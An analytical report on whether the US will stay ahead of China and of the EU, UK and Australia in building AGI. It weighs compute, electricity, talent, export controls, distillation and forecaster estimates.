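China generates about twice as much electricity as the US and is adding capacity very quickly. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* says China added 420 gigawatts in 2025, much of it solar and wind, and that Chinese industrial customers pay roughly half as much for electricity as large American firms.

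Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks people make too much of China's total electricity supply. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, so the total is a poor guide to how much is available for AI. More importantly, electricity is only useful for AI if there are advanced chips to run on it.

The data centre figures support her. According to BCG, the US had over 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 31, so the US had about 1.6 times as much. But BCG also cites an estimate that the US has eight times as much AI compute as China. If electricity were limiting China, we would expect the two ratios to be much closer.

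Cheap power helps China use inferior chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei therefore needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same nominal compute, but its electricity bill for that compute would be about the same as OpenAI's if it paid half the price per unit. The Huawei site is small by American standards, with 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

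Electricity is a more serious limit in the US, where companies have the chips and the money but face delays in getting new data centres connected and running. The EU had 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity, about a quarter of the American total. For Britain and Australia, Stanford HAI gives only the number of data centres, 523 in Britain and 314 in Australia. Such counts are nearly useless for comparing capacity, since they put Britain ahead of China, which has 449.

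### People

China trains 1.5 to 2 times as many PhDs in AI-related subjects as the US, according to Fortune. Stanford HAI found that Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

However, many of the best Chinese researchers work in America. Qian cites research showing that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US in 2025. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. Chinese laboratories find it harder to attract researchers because they pay about an eighth as much and their shortage of chips gives researchers less freedom to try out ideas.

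Stanford HAI also counted people outside China who had published AI research, filed patents or released data or models. The US had 220,520, the eight EU countries in the ranking had about 120,500 between them, Britain had 34,370 and Australia had 14,540. Australia had 53 per 100,000 inhabitants, slightly more than Britain's 50. This method can miss people at secretive companies who publish nothing, some of whom may be the most important in the field.

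The US is attracting fewer newcomers. Its net inflow, measured as a 12-month average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Britain's was 5.2, slightly higher than America's relative to the number of people it already has, while Germany and Australia had small net losses. If this continues, the American advantage in people will shrink slowly, because most of those who already moved there are staying.

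The table puts the newest figures side by side. A dash means that there is no like-for-like figure.

| Input | US | China | EU | UK | Australia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | — | — | — | Epoch AI |
| Share of AI compute by location, 2025–26 estimates | 75% | 15% | Under 5% | Within the 5% for all other countries | Within the 5% for all other countries | MUFG |
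| Share of AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | — | — | — | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by top technology companies, 2025 | Over $400bn | $63bn | — | — | — | BCG |
| AI revenue of leading developers, 2026 | $105bn a year (two companies) | About a tenth of that (six companies) | — | — | — | Epoch AI |
| Data centre capacity of all kinds, end of 2025 | Over 50 GW | 31 GW | 12 GW | — | — | BCG |
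| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | — | About 120,500 (eight countries) | 34,370 | 14,540 | Stanford HAI |
| Net flow of AI authors and inventors, 2025 | +26.0 | — | Germany −2.4, France +0.1 | +5.2 | −1.8 | Stanford HAI |

### What holds each country back?

China's main problem is chips. Janet Egan, a researcher at CNAS, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China’s AI progress". The figures on electricity and people also support this view.

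The EU is mainly short of money and compute. Eight of its members together have more than half as many AI authors and inventors as the US, yet Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 contains 50 from the US and only two from all of Europe, one of them British. Researchers at Epoch AI chose the models by hand, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but no plausible change in the criteria would close the gap.

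Britain has the same shortage, although Google DeepMind, in London, uses more compute than almost any other developer in the world. Most of the chips belong to its American parent, which can give them to someone else. Australia is also short of money and compute, and although it has many researchers for its population, it has only a fifteenth as many as the US.

US developers can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world can make chips and connect them to power. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share, but not for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could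 grow only as fast as chip production. American developers would still have the most compute, but their lead might not grow as quickly.

### Could a follower do more with less?

The best argument against treating compute as decisive is that better algorithms reduce how much of it a developer needs. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier with a small fraction of the chips. Their models are also cheap to use. BCG reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in May 2026, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5. Price is only loose evidence of efficiency, because GPT-5.5 was more capable and a company can also cut prices by accepting lower profits.

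Stanford HAI gives a more extreme example. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the American non-profit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. "Comparable" is generous, since the report's own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Still, a model that small would score much lower if size were all that mattered.

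Efficiency gains help the leader too. If an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese developer discovers how to train equally good models with half the compute, the effective gap falls from tenfold to fivefold. If the American developer learns the method three months later, the gap returns to tenfold and both have better models. A follower gains a lasting advantage only from a method that the leader can't discover or copy, and Chinese companies make copying easier by releasing most of their leading models with open weights.

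Compute also helps developers find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can test many more ideas, including ways to use fewer chips. A follower may still be lucky or more inventive, especially if AGI requires a new approach that nobody has tried at scale.

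## How likely is the United States to stay ahead of China until AGI?

The US will probably still be ahead if somebody builds AGI in the next few years, because China would have to catch up very fast with far fewer chips. If AGI takes decades, the present lead is weak evidence about who will build it. Forecasters mostly favor American companies, but few have considered the question by country.

### What forecasters expect

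Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025, and the first 61 forecasters gave Google's owner Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, Alphabet was at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%, and the combined chance of these three American companies had risen from 74% to 81%. The remaining 19% covers all other American developers and the rest of the world, so the forecast gives China less than 19%.

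I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers. Only 78 people had made a forecast by June (98 by October), and they were choosing between companies, so they may not have thought about countries. Anthropic gained eight points while its models were doing well, which suggests that forecasters partly project the current rankings forward. The question also stays open until 2075, so a bad forecast won't hurt anyone's score any time soon.

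In November 2025, the Manifold prediction market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which had 60 traders, gave five American companies a combined 81% chance. However, if nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever has made the most progress, which favours today's leaders.

Direct forecasts of the US against China are few and poor. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves "yes" if either country announces AGI, so it doesn't compare the two, and it had only three traders. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme that has since closed, came a little closer by asking how likely American and non-American developers each were to train a model with at least 10²⁷ computational operations before June 2027. That was about twice the estimate for the largest model at the time. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted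 Questions*, in December 2025 the crowd gave an American developer an 81% chance and a non-American developer a 55% chance. Both could happen, so these numbers don't show who would be first, but the crowd evidently didn't expect only American developers to train models this large.

Foreign policy experts disagree about whether there will be a clear leader. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a spring 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the capability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Very few chose the middle of the scale. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three actors, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

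### Why the date matters

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. The later AGI arrives, the smaller the speed advantage Chinese developers would need to catch up before then. To catch up within two years, they would have to make 31 months of American progress in 24 months, which is 29% faster. Over four years they would need to be 15% faster, and over 24 years only 2.4% faster.

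The chance of an upset also accumulates. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the US has the same chance *h* of permanently losing its lead every year. The probability that it still leads after *T* years is

P = (1 − h)ᵀ.

Forecasts of *T* vary widely. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In June, the forecast had been December 2032, so it became about two years earlier in less than five months.

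Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, based on a survey in April and May. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely.

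The gap is partly due to different definitions of AGI. The institute's survey defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that matches people at *most* cognitive work would meet the economic definition years before it met the survey's.

The table applies the formula to these dates, counting from the end of 2026.

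| Years until AGI | Forecast with about this date | US still leads if h = 5% | US still leads if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Early in the Metaculus range | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | Metaculus, central forecast | 81% | 66% |
| 10 | Metaculus, end of the range | 60% | 35% |
| 24 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 29% | 8% |

The least realistic assumption is that the US can never recover a lost lead. If it had a 10% chance each year of losing the lead and, once behind, a 10% chance each year of regaining it, its probability of being ahead after 24 years would be about 50%, compared with 8% if it could never recover. After four years, allowing for recovery only raises the probability from 66% to 70%. The long-range figures therefore depend much more on the choice of model than the short-range ones do.

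### Can export controls keep China behind?

China depends on American chips far more than its talk of self-sufficiency suggests. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million gaming cards that fall just below the limits in the export rules, and smuggle others, but they get access to the most by renting. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for about 300 Nvidia servers they had rented there, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

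The US Commerce Department tried to close this channel with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so a Chinese developer can't train a model near the frontier with the computing power still available without a licence.

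According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule treats linked data centres as one, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a large job between them. It also covers renting through a middleman, and chips already installed abroad if the owner starts using them to provide this kind of access. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is.

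Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could still approve many of them. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences. The department is taking comments until January 19 and may then change the rule.

If officials strictly enforce the new US chip controls, China could lose a lot of compute. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Strict enforcement would hurt Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance less, because they are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and have other businesses to pay for more. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are unprofitable and have to keep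 releasing new models to raise money.

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. If it loses overseas access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

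The rule had barely taken effect, so it can't be why Z.ai first fell behind. One source partly blamed better American defences against distillation. All of this comes from anonymous sources, but it fits what Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has openly told analysts about training of the company's models slowing down in future.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. It is easy to overreact to such news. The supply of chips matters more over several years, and it had changed much less than opinion about the American lead.

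### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

If Chinese developers keep up mainly through distillation, which means training on American models' answers, they may be good at following but unable to lead. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that, based on compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind the United States. It puts the actual gap at about six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps as much as having four times as many chips.

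ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives almost the same numbers but a broader explanation. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers learn which methods work without paying for the failed experiments, buy similar training material more cheaply, read American researchers' blog posts and perhaps benefit from espionage. If this is right, distillation explains only part of the roughly seven months China gains by following, and blocking it would set China back less than 80,000 Hours implies.

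There is plenty of evidence that distillation is common. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models.

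It is much harder to show how much distillation helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is catching up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American national security think tank SCSP, notes that Anthropic's counts of exchanges are allegations that nobody has independently verified, and that benchmark scores can't separate copied progress from original progress. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much a model learned from the exchanges.

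American defences seem to be having some effect. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot, finding it harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI, had started distilling Google's and Meta's models. So the defences will work well only if every leading American developer adopts them. But even unlimited distillation has a drawback for a country that wants to be first, because it depends on somebody else having built a better model. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who use it too much could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

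### How China could overtake the US

China has more developers capable of building strong models than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of them, compared with an American frontier that is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one or two Chinese companies fail, others can take their place, and having more independent teams makes it more likely that one will find a new method. Chinese companies can also build on each other's work when they release open weights.

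However, Gul doesn't expect one Chinese company to beat the leading American companies at everything. He imagines many companies that each win at something, as ByteDance has done with video, but AGI requires a single system with broad abilities. Dozens of developers also have to share China's limited supply of chips, and Americans can download Chinese models' open weights too.

The Chinese government could pool the country's chips in a single project, but it isn't clear that it wants to. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that limited resources and government priorities lead Chinese developers to compete on things other than frontier capability. This could change quickly if Beijing came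 to believe that AGI was close. Metaculus forecasters give an 11% chance that the first AGI will come from a government project, a figure that includes American projects.

China's best hope in the long run is to make its own chips. Gul reports that the food delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that a company can train a competitive model without Nvidia. Making enough Chinese chips is harder. CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, has begun producing HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

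If China solves these manufacturing problems in the 2030s, its huge electricity supply will become an advantage. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who expect China to win often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. This is a good objection to claims about China's position today, but a weaker one to forecasts for 2040, because China may have turned those resources into capabilities by then.

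### What could suddenly change the race?

A war or blockade around Taiwan would probably preserve the American lead at first, since the US already has far more chips installed and China is more exposed to a break in supply. It could also delay AGI by years, which would give China more time to build its own supply chain. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 53% of respondents thought a conflict between the US and China would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, but they weren't asked which country's.

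American policy could change without a war. In January 2026 the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, and ten months later it introduced the rule on overseas computing. Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the H200, to protect its own chip industry. If the US offered better chips in a trade deal and Beijing accepted, China could gain more compute in a year than Huawei can make. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. It competes with the companies that the controls hold back, but those companies do depend on American chips.

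China could erase the US lead in models overnight by stealing the weights of the best American model, though it would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to build the next one. If the stolen model could do most AI research, a Chinese developer could use it to automate its own research too. The race would then depend mostly on who could run more copies, which favours the US. Theft might therefore give China AGI very soon after the US, but not first. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

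### A rough estimate

American models have led Epoch AI's index continuously since 2023, but such a short record is weak evidence that they will stay ahead. Even if the US had a 10% chance of losing its lead each year, it would have about a two-in-three chance of keeping it for four years. The US advantage in chips is better evidence. China is unlikely to match American compute before 2030, and until it does, Chinese developers could take the lead only by progressing faster than American developers while running many fewer experiments. A 2% to 5% chance each year that the US loses its lead seems reasonable.

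Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives in about three years, a 35% chance that it takes about ten and a 15% chance that it takes about 24. These weights are closer to Metaculus's forecast because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is so demanding. If the US has a 2% risk of losing its lead each year, it would have an 85% chance of still leading when AGI arrives. If the yearly risk is 5%, the chance would be 68%. The probability is therefore roughly 70% to 85%. It would be 50% for someone who thinks the yearly risk is 10%, and above 85% for someone who expects AGI by 2029.

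The next year should provide useful evidence. If Moonshot and Z.ai release their flagships late and those models are a year behind, export controls and distillation defences are probably working, and the estimate should rise. It should also rise if American models start doing most of the research on their successors, since the leader would then benefit first. The worst news for the US would be a Chinese model that was trained on Chinese chips and beat the best American models on private tests, because its developer couldn't have done this by renting Nvidia chips, studying the test questions or copying a better model.

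## Could a developer from the EU, the UK or Australia take the lead?

A developer from the EU, the UK or Australia probably won't take the lead unless AGI is still decades away or turns out to need something other than vast numbers of chips. The EU has one developer of fairly competitive general-purpose models, Mistral, but it has a small fraction of its American rivals' money. Britain has excellent researchers, but its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner. Australia has no frontier developer.

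### Mistral

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from DeepMind, and Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample came from Meta. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads.

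The round was small by American standards. Mistral had raised about $4 billion by June, compared with $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. The new money brings Mistral's total to roughly $7.5 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. The average for OpenAI and Anthropic is more than $50 billion.

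Mistral is spending much of its money on compute. It borrowed $830 million for a data centre outside Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden (The Straits Times, *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mensch said the latest round would give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese laboratories have (IT Pro, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). That's plausible, because dozens of Chinese developers share a small national supply of chips. If Mistral gets that much compute and still trails Moonshot and DeepSeek, a shortage of chips can't be its only problem.

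Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October and scores less than half as high as the leading American model on the Artificial Analysis index. Negele and colleagues estimated that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025. Mistral's score suggests that the gap is now close to 12 months or longer.

Mistral may not need to lead to succeed. It sells open-weight models that companies can run on their own machines, and it argues that customers now care more about keeping control of their data and systems than about who has the most powerful model. Mensch says Mistral trains its own models so that it can promise customers better ones a year from now, a promise it could keep while staying a year behind OpenAI.

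### The gigafactories

The EU's largest public effort is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that companies, universities and public bodies could use to train and run models. They are part of InvestAI, an initiative that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025 and that aims to mobilise €200 billion.

The gigafactories account for about €30 billion of this, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Most of this money is still hypothetical. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, up to four smaller sites can each get a maximum of €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second. Up to three larger sites can each get a maximum of €200 million and then €800 million.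 If all seven received the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second.

Only the first billion is available now. The other four depend on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which politicians haven't agreed on, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Public money would pay only for chips, so private investors would have to cover the buildings, grid connections, staff and electricity. Some of the companies expected to bid have doubts, because they don't think many customers want to rent machines to train their own models. The tender requires an equal split between training and running models, while industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% running.

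The timetable has also slipped. Bids were due on November 12, but bidders for the larger sites now have until December 30 and bidders for the smaller ones until February 4, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. She hopes the projects can start within a year. Operators would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open, so the first gigafactory may not be running until 2028 or 2029.

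Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, giving it about four times the power of the largest data centre in the EU today, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). If all seven were built with chips like those Nvidia is selling this year, which average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, they would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in total. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI alone would have passed that total by the spring of 2026. The EU would also divide its compute among seven sites and many customers. It would still depend on American chip designers, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure bidders can get hardware.

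The EU has powerful public supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the top ten in the TOP500 ranking, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the ranking is a poor guide to computing capacity for AI, because it measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need and leaves out most of the private data centres where American developers train their models.

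### How much compute could Europe have by 2031?

The best available forecast is the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario about the continent's future with AI. It covers Britain and Norway as well as EU countries, and measures compute by data centres' electrical power.

The forecasters first estimated the world total, which they expect to rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold as chipmakers run into bottlenecks. As a check, they estimated how many chips could be made by the roughly 700 extreme ultraviolet machines they expect to exist by 2031. Half of those machines' capacity could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth of AI chips, so 370 is physically possible.

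The forecasters then added up the existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. These would give Europe about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Its share of the world total would rise from 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% because other regions would build faster. The US would have a bit less than 70%.

This estimate could easily be too high, since the forecasters assume that companies will build most of what they have announced. It could also be too low, because some plans are secret and others haven't been made yet. The forecasters think these errors partly cancel out, but they can't measure either one.

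They also describe a future in which Europe mobilises and reaches 15%. They chose this figure as a target, roughly on the way to matching Europe's 25% share of the world economy, rather than predicting what a more ambitious policy would achieve. Reaching it would take about 35 extra gigawatts, nearly three times the capacity of all EU data centres, AI and non-AI, at the end of 2025. Even if governments decided in 2026 to build this capacity, most of it would not open until 2030 or 2031.

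Even then, the US would have about 60% of the world's compute, four times Europe's share. Europe 2031 also expects a successful policy to attract investment from American companies, which would own part of Europe's compute. Its main goal is for Europe to own enough compute that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off its access to AI. That is sensible after what happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June, but it's much easier than overtaking OpenAI.

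### Is regulation holding Europe back?

Regulation is only one reason for Europe's weakness in AI, although critics often blame it, especially the EU AI Act and data protection law. Negele and colleagues list data regulation among the constraints on European AI companies, along with too little compute and capital, too few top researchers, and much higher electricity prices than in the US.

The AI Act doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for EU developers. Britain left the EU before the Act and has passed no similar law, but British-owned developers are not ahead of Mistral, and none has a model in the main rankings. American developers were already far ahead when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. They also have to comply with the Act when they sell in the EU, although huge companies can more easily afford the lawyers.

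If the EU repealed all of these rules, Mistral could train on more data and spend less on compliance, but it would still have raised only 4% as much money as OpenAI. Fear of regulation may explain part of that gap by keeping investors away. However, American investors including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Nvidia have backed Mistral anyway, while putting much more money into companies at home.

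Europe's division into many countries makes its shortage of money worse, as the gigafactories show. The Commission expected four or five proposals and got 77, for 60 locations. For building AGI, one site with 700,000 chips would be better than seven with 100,000 each. But 18 governments have joined the scheme, and most would struggle to justify to voters paying for a data centre in another country. Fakti's sources complained about demand, funding and the terms of the tender, not about the AI Act.

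Expensive electricity is also a disadvantage, but developers can reduce it by building where power is cheaper. Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, which have plenty of hydropower, and Mistral chose Sweden for its first data centre outside France. Regulation is therefore probably a less important cause of Europe's weakness than shortages of capital and compute.

### Is Google DeepMind British?

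Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, but the laboratory kept its headquarters in London, near several universities. It now develops Google's Gemini models and is one of the few organisations that could plausibly build AGI.

This gives the British government legal power over the people and offices in London. Britain also benefits because some people who leave DeepMind start companies nearby.

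However, Alphabet, Google's parent company, decides how many chips DeepMind gets, where to store its models' weights and whether to release them. If Alphabet disliked British policy, it could move the most sensitive work to California. The American government can also give Alphabet orders, and one like the June order to Anthropic could stop many of DeepMind's London researchers from using a model they had built. Britain could retaliate against Google, but it couldn't replace the model or the chips for those researchers.

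### British-owned developers

The most ambitious British-owned developer is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London in late 2025. Silver was one of the main researchers behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. In September it announced six more "cofounders", some of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

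Silver thinks today's language models can't reach superintelligence because they learn mostly from what people have written. He wants to build "superlearners", which would learn by trial and error in simulated environments and keep learning indefinitely. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that Silver also worked on, is a good precedent because it became superhuman at Go without studying any human games.

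But this method is unusually easy to use in Go, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play it millions of times and always tell who won. Nobody has a perfect simulation of running a company or discovering a drug, and it may take years to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Ineffable also relies on American hardware. It chose Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*), and Google is one of its investors.

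Recursive Superintelligence, another new company founded by a former DeepMind researcher, has raised $500 million. StartupCafe's *Cea mai mare finanțare seed primită de un startup european* (2026) describes it as British.

### What the British government is paying for

The British government was one of Ineffable's investors, through the Sovereign AI Fund that it launched in April 2026. According to its website, the fund has £500 million and typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. It also offers companies up to a million hours of processing time on a single advanced chip, which is equivalent to using 114 chips for a year. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do a million hours of an H100 chip's work in about 35 minutes.

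The government has also designated five AI Growth Zones, where it wants to speed up the construction of data centres, and opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reports that the government has committed £2 billion to expand Britain's compute twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that would be growth of about 1.8-fold a year, slower than the world's total compute is growing now. A separate £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. If the Metaculus forecast of AGI in late 2030 is right, this machine will open too late to help a British developer take the lead.

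Britain's latest AI package, announced in October, suggests that leading isn't the government's main aim. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for security, including biological and cyber defences and more money for the AI Security Institute. Another £138 million is for building up British AI companies and skills, including £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. In November the fund invested in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Britain is good at designing chips, so investing in them is sensible, but if Fractile succeeds, it will probably sell to American developers too.

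Executives from BT, the AI company Cosine and other firms want much more. In September they asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Some of these companies would benefit from the contracts, so they aren't neutral judges of how much Britain needs. Even the £4 billion a year they want would be small compared with what American developers spend.

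### Australia

No Australian developer trains frontier models or has a model in the main international rankings, although the country has plenty of researchers for its size.

Australia's best assets are land, sunshine and political stability, which appeal to companies looking for data centre sites. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, aims to attract this investment. Amazon had already promised A$20 billion for Australian data centres between 2025 and 2029, and OpenAI agreed to work with the Australian company NextDC on a A$7 billion site in Sydney. Even as a host, Australia has strong competition. Europe 2031 lists planned sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but describes several of Australia's as in the hundreds of megawatts.

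Hosting data centres would not make Australia a leader in AGI development. If OpenAI trained the first AGI in Sydney, Australia would gain construction jobs and tax revenue, but no more control over OpenAI than the United Arab Emirates has through the data centre in Abu Dhabi. To lead, Australia would need its own developer with tens of billions of dollars, and nobody has proposed one.

### One year of American spending

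Given OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and the well over $100 billion each has raised from investors, $50 billion is a cautious guess at what a leading American developer can spend in a year, or nearly $1 billion a week. The table shows how quickly such a developer could spend the money in each public programme, at exchange rates of about $1.16 per euro, $1.37 per pound and $0.66 per Australian dollar.

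| Programme | Amount | In US dollars | Time to spend it at $50bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, with private money | €30bn | $35bn | 8 months |
| EU gigafactories, all public money | €10bn | $12bn | 12 weeks |
| EU gigafactories, EU money available now | €1bn | $1.2bn | 8 days |
| UK compute expansion to 2030 | £2bn | $2.7bn | 20 days |
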